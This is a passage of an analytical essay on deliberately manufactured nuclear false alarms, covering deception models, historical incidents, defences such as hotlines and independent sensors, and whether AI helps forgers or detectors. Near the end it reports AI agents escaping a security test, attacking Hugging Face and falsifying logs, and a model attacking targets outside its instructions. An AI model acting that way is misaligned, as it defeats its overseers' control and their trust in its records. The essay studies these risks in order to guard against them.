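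The result depends on *d* being larger than μ. If *d* is smaller, a leader who expects hostility backs down, and the provocateur has no influence. The result also depends on many leaders being undecided. Suppose costs run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, because most leaders consider starting a war far worse than anything they could gain or lose by it. Each leader is then hostile about 2 per cent of the time, and the provocateur lowers the probability that both stay peaceful only from 95.9 to 95.7 per cent.

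For this reason the model fits alerts and mobilisations much better than nuclear launches. Leaders lose little by putting bombers in the air and could lose a lot by keeping them grounded when the other side's are up, so many might decide either way. Very few would be undecided about launching nuclear weapons, especially if their forces could survive an attack. The model also differs from a manufactured alarm because its provocateur acts openly, tells no lies and knows what A is thinking, whereas a hacker in a third country would know much less. In the model, a provocateur who does not know what A is thinking may, in calm times, only make B hostile while A stays peaceful, so an outsider who wanted a war would do better to wait until both sides were already afraid.

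### Hiding behind a more suspicious state

A third party who works in secret has to choose whom to impersonate. In the 2020 model, when one state attacks more often, the defender suspects it more and everyone else less. The others then face less risk of retaliation and attack more as well. Baliga and colleagues extend the model by letting one attacker imitate the others, and find that he will most often pose as a state that is aggressive and easy to imitate, detect and identify. Evidence that points to an easily identified state is more convincing, so the real attacker comes under less suspicion.

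The main example is the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. American officials concluded that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, had carried it out using North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was an obvious suspect because the United States had already blamed it for hacking Sony Pictures. In another case, Russian hackers used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East.

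The Olympic disguise did not last. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that somebody had forged part of the program to resemble North Korean work, and American officials were blaming Russia about two weeks after the ceremony. That was a failure for a hacker who hoped to stay hidden, but under launch on warning, a disguise that lasted even two days would be far more than enough. Nobody had to respond to the Olympic attack within minutes, so the investigators could finish their work first.

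Better detection can make wrong blame worse. The paper illustrates this with invented numbers, using Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. It misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. A Saudi attack is equally likely to go unnoticed, to look Israeli or to look Saudi. Israel attacks at four-fifths of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. An attack that looks Israeli is then 76 per cent likely to be Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

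Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss now look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is only 38 per cent likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity. The extra Saudi attacks lower the probability that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli to 62 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel too. Israel then also attacks at every opportunity, and the better sensors have left Iran with no deterrence.

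Something similar could happen with missiles launched at sea, because several countries now have nuclear-missile submarines and satellites would not show whose had fired. But a government that knew this would hesitate before retaliating, and its hesitation might also tempt an attacker.

### Saving the deception for the highest stakes

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which one country made another believe that a nuclear attack was under way. This is limited evidence that no country can do it, because a country with a way to do it would often have reason to wait. Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) explains that using a double agent, a broken code or a new deception risks revealing it, so a rational owner waits until the stakes pass a certain threshold.

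Axelrod illustrated the threshold with dice. His figures match a game in which a player rolls a die, then either pays the number shown, in dollars, to roll again or stops and collects twice that number. On average, he wins $7 if he always stops at the first roll. His best strategy is to wait for a three or higher, which wins him $8.25 on average. If he holds out for a six, he loses an average of $3 because rerolling costs too much.

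A few international crises matter far more than the rest, so a secret way of faking an alarm can be worth saving for one of them. Suppose the method has a 95 per cent chance of staying secret each year, a severe crisis has a 1 in 20 chance of occurring each year, and using the method in a severe crisis is worth a hundred times as much as using it in an ordinary year. Waiting for the crisis is then worth about 51 times as much as using the method now. Egypt fits this pattern if Sadat staged the earlier exercises on purpose, because he saved the real attack for when Israel's inattention mattered most.

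The absence of a known case is therefore weak evidence. It is some evidence against several governments having a reliable method and using it freely, but the record would look the same if nobody had a method or if somebody were saving one. A warning system's good record in calm years is also a poor guide to how it would perform in a crisis, when deceivers would have most reason to act. Axelrod thought leaders would tend to be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes became large.

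He also described an exception. If the risk of discovery grows with time rather than with use, a method may become worthless during a long peace, so its owner has a reason to use it early, for instance to influence what weapons the other side buys. This applies especially to software, because an intruder who finds a hidden flaw in a rival's network may lose it to the next update before a war begins. For deceptions that depend on such flaws, the absence of known cases is therefore slightly stronger evidence.

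Some deliberate false alarms could also be missing from the record because governments mistook them for accidents. NORAD never reproduced the precise fault behind the alarm of November 1979. Nothing suggests that anyone caused that alarm deliberately, and an adversary would have had great difficulty getting into the computers at Cheyenne Mountain. But engineers looking for a fault may stop when they find a plausible one, so a careful deceiver would plant one.

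## Reducing the effect of false alarms: independent checks, direct communication and forces that can wait

A government may never learn whether a false alarm was an accident or a deception, so it needs defences that work against both. Some make a forgery harder to produce or easier to expose, while others limit the harm a successful one can do.

### Sensors and software that fail separately

The Norwegian rocket of 1995 shows the value of a second type of sensor. Russian radar crews at first could not tell it from a submarine's missile. According to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, a Russian research group, the rocket was heading away from Russia, but on a path from which a missile could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. Russia's warning satellites, which were working at the time, reassured the country's leaders, according to an analysis by the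 Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. The satellites presumably showed that no missiles were leaving American silos.

Even sensors of different types can fail together if they share a computer, a communications line or a supplier. In the earlier example, two independent sensors both gave an accidental false alarm about once in 100 million days. If one in a hundred of each sensor's false alarms came from something they share, both would give a false alarm about once in a million days. Removing the shared cause would help far more than adding sensors that also shared it, which would hardly change the figure.

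Writing programs separately prevents fewer shared failures than one might expect. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions made few errors, but at least two failed together on more than a thousand cases, far more than if their errors had been independent. The students had tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

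Two AI models trained on the same simulated missile attacks would probably share even more mistakes. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, distinguishes neural networks, whose decisions people may be unable to explain or reproduce, from older software that follows fixed rules. She thinks AI could give leaders more time by recognising patterns faster, but could also raise false alarms. A government could run both kinds of software and treat a disagreement between them as a reason for doubt.

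Separate ownership of warning sensors helps protect against spies and corrupted suppliers. The Royal Air Force runs the missile-warning radar at Fylingdales, in northern England, and shares its data with the United States. An intruder who broke into an American contractor would not automatically reach the British crew, who could use a separate line to report what their radar was detecting.

A deceiver facing these defences would look for anything the systems still have in common. He could also stage preparations for an attack, because independent sensors would all correctly detect the same troops and ships.

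### Proving where data came from

Authentication protects data on their way from the sensor to the officers. With a shared secret key, anyone who can check a message can also forge one. This became a problem when American scientists considered putting seismic sensors in the Soviet Union to detect secret nuclear tests. The Soviet authorities would want to read everything the sensors transmitted, to be sure that the sensors weren't being used to spy. If reading the data required the secret key, the Soviets could have used it to forge recordings that showed no test.

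Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked out how to use digital signatures instead. The sensor signs each message with a private key that never leaves it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but they can't use that key to sign messages. Stations that monitor the world for nuclear tests under the 1996 test-ban treaty sign their data this way. The same method would let a government accept data from an ally's sensor, or even a rival's, without worrying that someone had altered it in transit.

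A digital signature on the data would not reveal that somebody had shaken the ground beside the seismometer. An intruder who could not forge signatures might still damage them, causing the system to reject genuine data. Officers would then have to decide what the missing data meant, as they do when somebody jams a radar.

### Hotlines

When the evidence is ambiguous, a government can ask its rival what is happening. This helps most when it has observed the rival's behaviour but is unsure of the intent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, lists 17 hotlines that governments set up between 1963 and 2024.

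The hotline proved useful on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. American carrier aircraft set off towards the ship, and Soviet commanders might have concluded that the United States was entering the war. President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without forging anything, a third party had caused a movement that the Soviet Union could easily have misread.

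Governments do not always use their hotlines. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 km into Pakistan. According to Alberque and colleagues, India did not alert Pakistan by hotline and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still maintain that it was deliberate. Many American attempts to reach China's military by hotline have failed, partly because the Communist Party insists on controlling direct communication with the United States. Between August 2022 and November 2023 China refused almost all senior military contact.

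A government may learn little from calling its rival, even when the line works. Suppose an alarm has a 0.47 chance of being real, as in the earlier example with one sensor and a deceiver, and the government calls the rival it suspects. The rival will deny that it is attacking whether or not it is, since a false denial carries no penalty and keeps the government waiting while the missiles fly. Because an innocent rival and a guilty one would give the same answer, the probability stays at 0.47.

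The call helps if the rival can show something that an attacker could not easily show, such as bombers parked where the government's own satellites can see them. If an innocent rival could pass such a test in time in 90% of cases, and an attacker in 10%, passing would lower the probability of an attack to 0.09 and failing would raise it to 0.89.

This is why a hotline helps more against a third party's deception than against the rival's own. If a third party has framed the rival, the rival wants to pass the test, and it has its own sensors and records, which may expose a forgery that fooled only one side. If the rival manufactured the alarm itself, perhaps to see how the government would react, it controls the answers and learns from the call that the trick worked.

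A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union addressed part of this problem by requiring each to notify the other immediately of any interference with its missile-warning systems. Soviet negotiators had also wanted the two countries to act jointly against attacks by third parties.

A deceiver who could forge messages on the hotline might send a threat that seemed to confirm a false alarm, or a reassurance before a real attack. The 1963 line carried typed text instead of speech, which gave translators time and would now prevent a forger from using a cloned voice. Each government encrypted its messages with tapes of random characters, which it delivered through its embassy in the other's capital and used only once.

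Such a tape makes a message unreadable, but it does not show whether someone changed the message on the way. The machine combined each typed character with one from the tape, so somebody who controlled the cable and had guessed the text of a message could have calculated how to turn it into a different message of the same length. Routine test messages would have been the easiest to guess. An authentication code lets the recipient detect such changes.

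A deceiver could also cut the line. The more reliable a line has been, the more alarming its loss becomes, so governments are safer with several channels that follow different routes. Officers who already know each other are harder to impersonate than strangers. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, lists the lack of contact between the American and Russian militaries as one condition that makes accidental conflict more likely. In February 2026 the two countries agreed to restore the contact between senior commanders that they had suspended before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

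### Announcing launches in advance

In an agreement signed on 31 May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about every long-range ballistic missile launch, from land or sea, at least 24 hours ahead. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will land, and is sent through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that the two governments had agreed to set up the year before. Negotiators had first drafted the rule for a larger arms treaty. According to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), the two sides' wording was already so similar that the United States proposed signing it separately.

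Alberque and colleagues know of no disruption since then. Russia claims that it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, in February 2023. Neither side has accused the other of stopping, which Alberque and colleagues take as a sign that compliance continued after the treaty expired in February 2026. This evidence is indirect because most of the information is confidential. It shows that the notices arrive, but not that one has ever prevented a launch. A notice also has to reach the right people, and the Norwegian one in 1995 did not.

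Launch notices prevent observers from misreading real launches. They do not stop an intruder from altering warning data, and they may slightly help a forger. If a rival announces all its tests, observers are less likely to dismiss a faked, unannounced launch as a test.

An attacker could announce a test and fire a real strike instead, though tracking would soon show that the missiles were not heading for the announced area. A 2005 pact between India and Pakistan allows several launches within a five-day window, and Alberque and colleagues see this as a loophole that could deepen fears of a surprise attack combined with a test. Countries can also give notice of a real attack, as Russia did in November 2024 when it notified the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine.

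China has no such agreement with the United States, possibly because it fears that American intelligence would learn from notices when to watch. It did inform several countries, including the United States, before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

### The joint warning centre that never opened

In September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that their countries would share data from their warning systems. Russian and American officers provided a model the following year, when they worked together in Colorado Springs over the New Year in case computers failed as the date changed to 2000. In June 2000 the governments of Clinton and President Putin signed a plan for a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together around the clock. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000)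 reports that the center would cost $7 million and occupy a renovated schoolhouse, which the two countries expected to have ready by June 2001.

Under the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), the United States and Russia would each share the time, place and direction of the launches that their satellites and radars detected, as quickly as possible. They would begin with their own long-range missiles and space rockets and later add other countries' launches.

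The same memorandum barred construction until the two governments had agreed who would pay for any damage, which they never did. According to a Fox News report from about 2001, Russia also wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in. President George W. Bush gave priority to missile defence, which Russia opposed. Russia refused to carry out a companion agreement on launch notices while NATO's missile-defence plans advanced. Talks resumed under President Obama, but the governments gave up after Russia violated the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

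The centre could have exposed a false alarm that affected only one country's sensors or data. If it had existed in 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five missiles, a Soviet officer could have asked an American there whether American sensors had detected any. But the American would presumably have said no even in a real attack. The memorandum also called for the two sides to share processed data without identifying the sensors that produced them, so neither could have checked the other's reports independently.

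The Cato Institute's analysis argued that the United States should help Russia obtain and maintain its own satellites. This looks like the better remedy for deception by a rival, because Russian officers would believe their own satellites even when they would not believe an American. They might still have had doubts about satellites the United States had helped pay for.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

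At their summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' versions. The American text uses "SI incidents" where the Chinese text uses "AI incidents", because the Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one purpose of the wider dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

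A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what either side should do after an alert. By late November, there was no public sign that the channel had begun operating.

The channel could help when an intrusion affects warning data. If an AI agent escaped from a company's test and broke into another country's military network, that country might mistake the intrusion for preparation for an attack. A prompt admission could correct that impression. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that leaders on both sides should hear quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command.

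But a government can report only what it knows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy whom VOA also interviewed, says both countries would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report incidents. The companies may not know about every incident either. VOA notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A state that had broken into its rival's network on purpose could also use the channel to blame the intrusion on a runaway agent.

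### Forces that can wait

A government whose weapons would survive an attack needs strong evidence before it launches, so it can tolerate mistakes in all these measures. If no forged alarm could provide enough evidence, a deceiver who wants a launch has no reason to forge one. This protection holds whether the false evidence comes through the sensors, the data or observed behaviour, because the government does not have to recognise the forgery in time.

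Waiting also makes an attack much harder to fake. A government that acts only after an attack has landed looks for the flash, shock wave and radiation of nuclear explosions. To fake these, a deceiver would need a real nuclear weapon, as the strategists who wrote about catalytic war assumed. The deceiver could still try to make someone else look responsible, but the victim would have days or weeks to investigate.

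Britain comes closest to this arrangement. It has kept a missile submarine at sea continuously since 1969 and has no land-based nuclear missiles to lose, so a prime minister would have little reason to launch before impact. For decades, China had a small force of land-based missiles and no system for detecting launches, and it planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack. American defence officials now believe it is building the sensors needed to launch on warning. No attack or convincing false alarm has tested either country's approach.

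Cost is the obvious objection. Britain officially estimates that its next four missile submarines will cost £31 billion, with another £10 billion in reserve. A poorer state might rely on mobile launchers, which are cheaper, but satellites can search for them.

The United States would also have to accept that it might lose its land-based missiles, about 400 of them in 450 silos. Each carries one warhead, so an attacker who aimed two warheads at every silo would use 900 to destroy 400, and several hundred US warheads would remain on submarines at sea. William Perry, a former defence secretary, argued in 2016 for retiring the silo missiles because they could tempt a president to launch on a false alarm. Supporters of the missiles reply that they force an attacker to use all those warheads and provide a backup in case somebody learns to find submarines.

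The objection about leadership is harder to answer, because submarines are no use as a deterrent if an attack kills everyone who could order them to fire. Britain's solution is a handwritten letter from the prime minister, sealed in a safe aboard each submarine, telling the commander what to do if the government no longer exists. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one way to check whether the government has survived is to find out whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

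The letters remove the need for a hurried decision in London, but a deceiver could target a submarine instead. He would have to cut off one submarine and convince its crew, who would have fewer ways to check than a government does, that the country had been destroyed. He would also have to keep up the deception for much longer than ten minutes.

Forces that can wait also do not stop a deceiver from provoking an alert.

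### Keeping humans in the decision

Recent diplomacy has focused on who decides to launch. Shanahan notes that the November 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons is not binding. A month later, in the annual defence act, Congress declared it American policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress attached no penalty for breaching this policy.

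In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution urging nuclear-armed states to keep human control over any nuclear command systems that include AI. Almost 120 states voted for it, fewer than ten voted against and more than forty abstained. The United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals, voted against it.

Trump and Xi discussed military AI more broadly in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had spoken of keeping AI under human control.

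An older commitment comes closer to covering attack warning. Shanahan cites a 2022 paper in which the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could include the work of warning officers. The original draft of an American declaration on military AI used the same phrase, but the final version leaves it out.

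Even this broader promise does not guarantee that the information is true. A person who sees only a false report and compares its stated probability with a threshold does the same thing as a computer, but more slowly. People improve the decision when they have information that the system lacks, as Petrov did in 1983. The officers who nearly boarded a Chinese ship in 2026 at first had no reason to doubt the report. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Such disclosure might have given those officers a reason for doubt.

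A person may also refuse to launch out of horror, whatever the screens show. That would stop some launches based on false alarms, but a government cannot rely on it. A deceiver would study the people as well as the machines, and avoid anything that had made officers like Petrov suspicious.

### A far more capable deceiver

Human judgement would probably fail early against a deceiver far more capable than today's intelligence services, because the deceiver could work out what each official would find convincing and supply it through several channels at once. Hotlines would also become less reliable, though an innocent rival could still point to bombers or silos that the government could inspect with its own sensors.

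Authentication depends on mathematical problems that even a superintelligence might be unable to solve, but a very capable deceiver would be much better at breaking into the computers that store the keys.

Independent sensing would be harder to spoof because intelligence alone cannot produce a missile's plume. A deceiver would have a better chance of success by breaking into the computers that report what the satellites detect. A government could make this harder by sending some raw sensor data to officers over separate lines and displaying them on simple equipment that nobody can reprogram remotely.

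Forces that can wait depend less than the other safeguards on outwitting the deceiver, but they depend on leaders believing that the forces would survive an attack. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submarines and mobile launchers reliably could destroy this confidence and make a first strike more tempting. A deceiver might have a similar effect without finding any submarines, by planting evidence that somebody had found them all. A navy would struggle to disprove this, since a submarine may never detect a skilful pursuer. Leaders who believed the evidence would think they had much more to lose by waiting, which would lower their launch threshold before any false alarm arrived. A state that also keeps bombers or mobile missiles is less exposed, because the deceiver would have to cast doubt on each type of force separately.

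## Whether more capable AI favours the deceiver or the deceived

An AI system that could convince a navy that someone had found all its submarines might also be able to show that the evidence was forged. Writers on nuclear strategy disagree about which ability will matter more as AI improves. But most of them are writing about hidden weapons, which is a different problem from false alarms.

### Geist's case for the hider

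Edward Geist thinks AI will help those who hide more than those who search. He starts from a 1996 forecast by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. Lin repeats the forecast in his review of Geist's book. That period is over, and no country can do this.

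In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) expect searchers to keep failing because a state has complete data on its own forces, while its rival must model them from partial observations, some of them false. The state can therefore model how its forces look to a sensor and design disguises accordingly. Geist and Blumenthal also describe the method then used to make deepfakes, in which one program produces fakes while a second tries to detect them, and each improves in response to the other. A military version could produce the radar or radio signature of a missile launcher. Most image generators now work differently, but a forger who gets hold of any detector can still use it to improve his forgeries.

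Geist and Blumenthal call an automated planner of such deceptions a "fog of war machine". It could confuse a rival without convincing it of anything false. They illustrate this with a computer-generated picture that looks at first like an ordinary room but contains no object anyone can identify. Similarly, a planner could arrange decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment so that a rival's analysts collect plenty of data but learn little from it. According to Karadeniz, Geist calls this aim "Anti-WOPR", after the computer in the 1983 film *WarGames* that shows American officers a Soviet attack that isn't happening.

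Adding sensors helps the searcher less than one might expect. To follow a group of launchers, analysts must work out which detection belongs to which vehicle each time a satellite passes. Ten vehicles and ten detections can be matched in about 3.6 million ways. Fast methods can find the best match between two sets without trying every combination, but no known method is both fast and exact in every case for three or more sets, so the software has to approximate. Geist and Blumenthal write that current systems work fairly well when there is little clutter and get worse quickly as it increases. Some specialists also think the usual methods are unsound, which would mean they could give a wrong answer even with good data and flawless software. A deceiver's AI could search for situations that cause such errors.

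Geist and Blumenthal add that wrong assumptions lead even a superintelligence to wrong conclusions. That is true, but how often a superintelligence would make wrong assumptions is still an open question. A much better analyst might have foreseen the sunlight that fooled the Soviet satellites in 1983, or checked the same spot with another sensor. But no analyst can distinguish two situations that produce exactly the same data. The claim is therefore most convincing when the deceiver controls everything the analyst receives, and much less convincing when the analyst can collect other data.

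### Why Geist is cautiously optimistic

Geist does not think this weakens deterrence. A first strike has to destroy nearly all the victim's weapons to succeed, so a state that can confuse its rival's sensors has less to fear from one. Geist, as quoted by Karadeniz, writes that states will "seek security by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness".

A state hiding its launchers has an advantage over a rival trying to find them all. Suppose the state has 50 mobile launchers and the rival has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the rival has only an 8 per cent chance of finding all 50, and two or three will go undetected on average. If decoys cut the chance of finding each launcher to 80 per cent, an average of ten will go undetected. The rival must also hit the launchers it finds, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future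 of Strategic Stability*, points out that a launcher may have moved by the time the information reaches the forces meant to destroy it.

James Johnson, who wrote the scenarios of catalytic war, takes the other side. Lin quotes his view that AI could make hunting for mobile nuclear weapons "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before", but replies that this assumes the hunted state does not adapt. When radar exposed bombers, air forces began to fly low and drop chaff, and Lin expects the owners of missile launchers to respond similarly. Because a state knows its own weapons best, it can test countermeasures against simulated attacks that its rival can only guess at. In their *Introduction* to a set of essays in the journal *Texas National Security Review*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) recall that protesters in Hong Kong used handheld lasers, masks and umbrellas to defeat surveillance cameras,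 and ask why nobody could do the same for mobile missiles.

Geist's optimism only partly applies to manufactured alarms, because it depends on confused governments doing nothing. A government planning a first strike needs to know where almost every enemy missile is, so it holds back if its information is unclear. But a government that has just received an alarm may decide that waiting for clearer information is too risky, and under launch on warning it might fire.

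Hiding still helps indirectly, because a state that expects its weapons to survive loses less by waiting. In the earlier example, a vulnerable state launched on an alarm that was 47 per cent likely to be real, because its launch threshold was 44 per cent. If decoys halve the loss it expects from waiting through a real attack, the threshold rises to 62 per cent and the state waits. But Geist and Blumenthal also expect better deception to produce "a more jittery world", in which neither side can trust even a sincere effort at openness. If that suspicion doubles the state's estimate of the daily chance of attack, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, it will judge the alarm 64 per cent likely to be real, which is above the new threshold, and launch.

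The hider also loses some of his advantage in knowledge when he turns to faking attacks. He still knows how his own missiles look in flight, but he can't examine the warning system he has to fool, and he can't rehearse. A third party may not even know how the missiles look. The owner of the warning system becomes the hider, and can keep secret which sensors it has and how it compares their reports.

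### Better analysis and new openings

The main argument that AI favours the receiver is that it may help leaders pick out real signals from noise (Trinkunas and Lin). Horowitz adds that recognising a launch faster could give them more time to think. Satellites already detect a launch almost at once, so AI would save time in checking the warning, which took officers about six minutes in the false alarm of November 1979. Software that compared the warning display with the raw sensor reports could have found in seconds that they disagreed.

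AI can also make up for missing data. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, notes that during most of the nuclear age only a few satellites provided launch warning, so losing any one was serious. Modern networks have many more sensors, and software can fill some of the gaps if several fail, so a deceiver who fakes or blinds a single sensor achieves less than before.

A deceiver may achieve more by attacking the centres where sensor data are combined. Schneider uses percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks fall apart as their parts fail. A network that depends on a few big hubs can collapse after a few losses, while one made of many small, well-connected points can lose a large share of them and keep working. Today's intelligence networks have many sensors but increasingly send their data to a few large processing centres, because machine learning works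 best on large, standardised datasets. These networks also serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an intruder trying only to confuse an enemy in a conventional war could corrupt nuclear warning as well. Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), which introduces a podcast interview with her, says the danger of data manipulation grows as AI becomes part of these networks.

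In the abstract of her essay in *Texas National Security Review*'s *Roundtables*, Schneider ranks attacks that exploit trust in data as the most dangerous for escalation. She also reports a good deal of evidence, from studies of large collections of cyberattacks, war games and survey experiments, that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises. That is reassuring about operations that steal files or break centrifuges, but the known cases include no false attack warning, so they can't show how a government would respond to one.

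Horowitz thinks the balance will change with experience. Users of a new technology tend to trust it too much at first, then too little after some accidents, and only later about as much as it deserves. A government in the first stage would believe an AI that a deceiver had fooled, and one in the second might ignore an AI that had correctly identified a fake. Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous. He cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated adviser. Those without it did better. Those with it missed events that the adviser failed to flag, and followed its bad advice even when other indicators, which were always right, contradicted it.

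*Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) says the hopeful arguments depend on conditions that are rare, such as transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and trust between rivals. This is a fair objection to plans for rivals to use AI together, but a weaker one to a government using AI to check its own warning data, which needs nobody else's cooperation. Zatsepina's point about differing ideas of deterrence is harder to dismiss. Russian doctrine treats deterrence as a continuous activity in peace and war, using both military and non-military measures, while Western writers usually mean a threat that prevents an attack. An AI that had learned what threats mean from one tradition could misread the other, and a deceiver who noticed the error could exploit it.

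Horowitz says that AI is at too early a stage in nuclear systems for anyone to settle the argument with evidence.

### What a perfect detector could not do

Text is the easiest evidence to forge, and there is a mathematical limit on how well anyone can detect the forgeries. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) express this limit using the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that human writing falls in the set and the probability that machine writing does. It ranges from 0, when the two are indistinguishable, to 1, when they never produce the same text.

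A detector works by flagging some set of texts as machine-made. By the definition of TV, the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by no more than TV. If TV is 0.2 and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine messages, it can therefore catch at most 21 per cent of the forgeries. Researchers summarise performance across all such settings with a number called AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen forgery as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine text. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Averaging the limit over every possible rate of wrong flags gives

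AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For a total variation distance of 0.2, the best possible score is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Even a superintelligence could not beat this, because the limit depends only on the texts.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the limit loosens when the detector has many texts from the same source. Suppose some feature appears in 60 per cent of forged messages and 40 per cent of genuine ones, which by itself gives a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2. With 100 independent messages, counting the feature would identify the source correctly about 98 per cent of the time. An agency that had intercepted a rival's traffic for months could do this, but a president judging a single order could not. A good enough forger could also push TV close to zero.

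A reader who has only the text depends on what the forger chose to write. A warning radar has an advantage because a false echo has to come from the right direction, as in PALLADIUM. A superintelligence might instantly calculate a perfect false echo and still have no way to send it from above the Arctic. Each additional sensor in a different place adds a measurement that the forger has to get right, which increases the difference between real and fake data, much as the hundred messages did.

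This protection ends once the sensor's report becomes a digital message, so a very capable deceiver would have good reason to attack the network instead of trying to fool the sensor.

### What AI systems had shown by late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute tests this skill on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to take over completely, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a model from Anthropic was the first to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The simulated company had no staff trying to stop the model, which was not penalised for setting off alarms.

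According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute tested an early version of the OpenAI model with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, the method used against SolarWinds, on targets outside its instructions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. All the attacks were simulated.

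The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 was a real attack. OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, in a security test meant to keep them isolated. METR, an American group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The falsified logs are the most relevant detail for warning systems, because the network's owners would have relied on them to learn what had happened.

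Hugging Face is a commercial service that anyone can reach over the internet, whereas a missile-warning network uses private links and some old equipment, and its officers can compare reports that arrive by separate routes. No AI system has been publicly tested against anything like it. Even an intruder who got in would need to know what a convincing attack looks like to those officers, and none of the 2026 results measures that. The owner of a network can also use the same models to find and repair flaws in its own software before an enemy finds them. Old military systems that are hard to update would benefit least.

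AI has also become more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The experiments did not involve officials trained to expect deception, or decisions that could lead to nuclear war. The results matter more for strategic warning, where a deceiver has weeks to cultivate a source or impersonate a colleague, than for the ten minutes of a missile alarm, when the deceiver would struggle to start a conversation.

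### Equal and unequal rivals

If AI improves both forging and checking, the gains may cancel out. Suppose, as in the earlier example with two sensors, that a deceiver's attempts to fake an attack fool the radar one time in ten. An alarm that both sensors confirm is then 91 per cent likely to be real. If the deceiver's AI and the receiver's improve together, that probability may hardly change.

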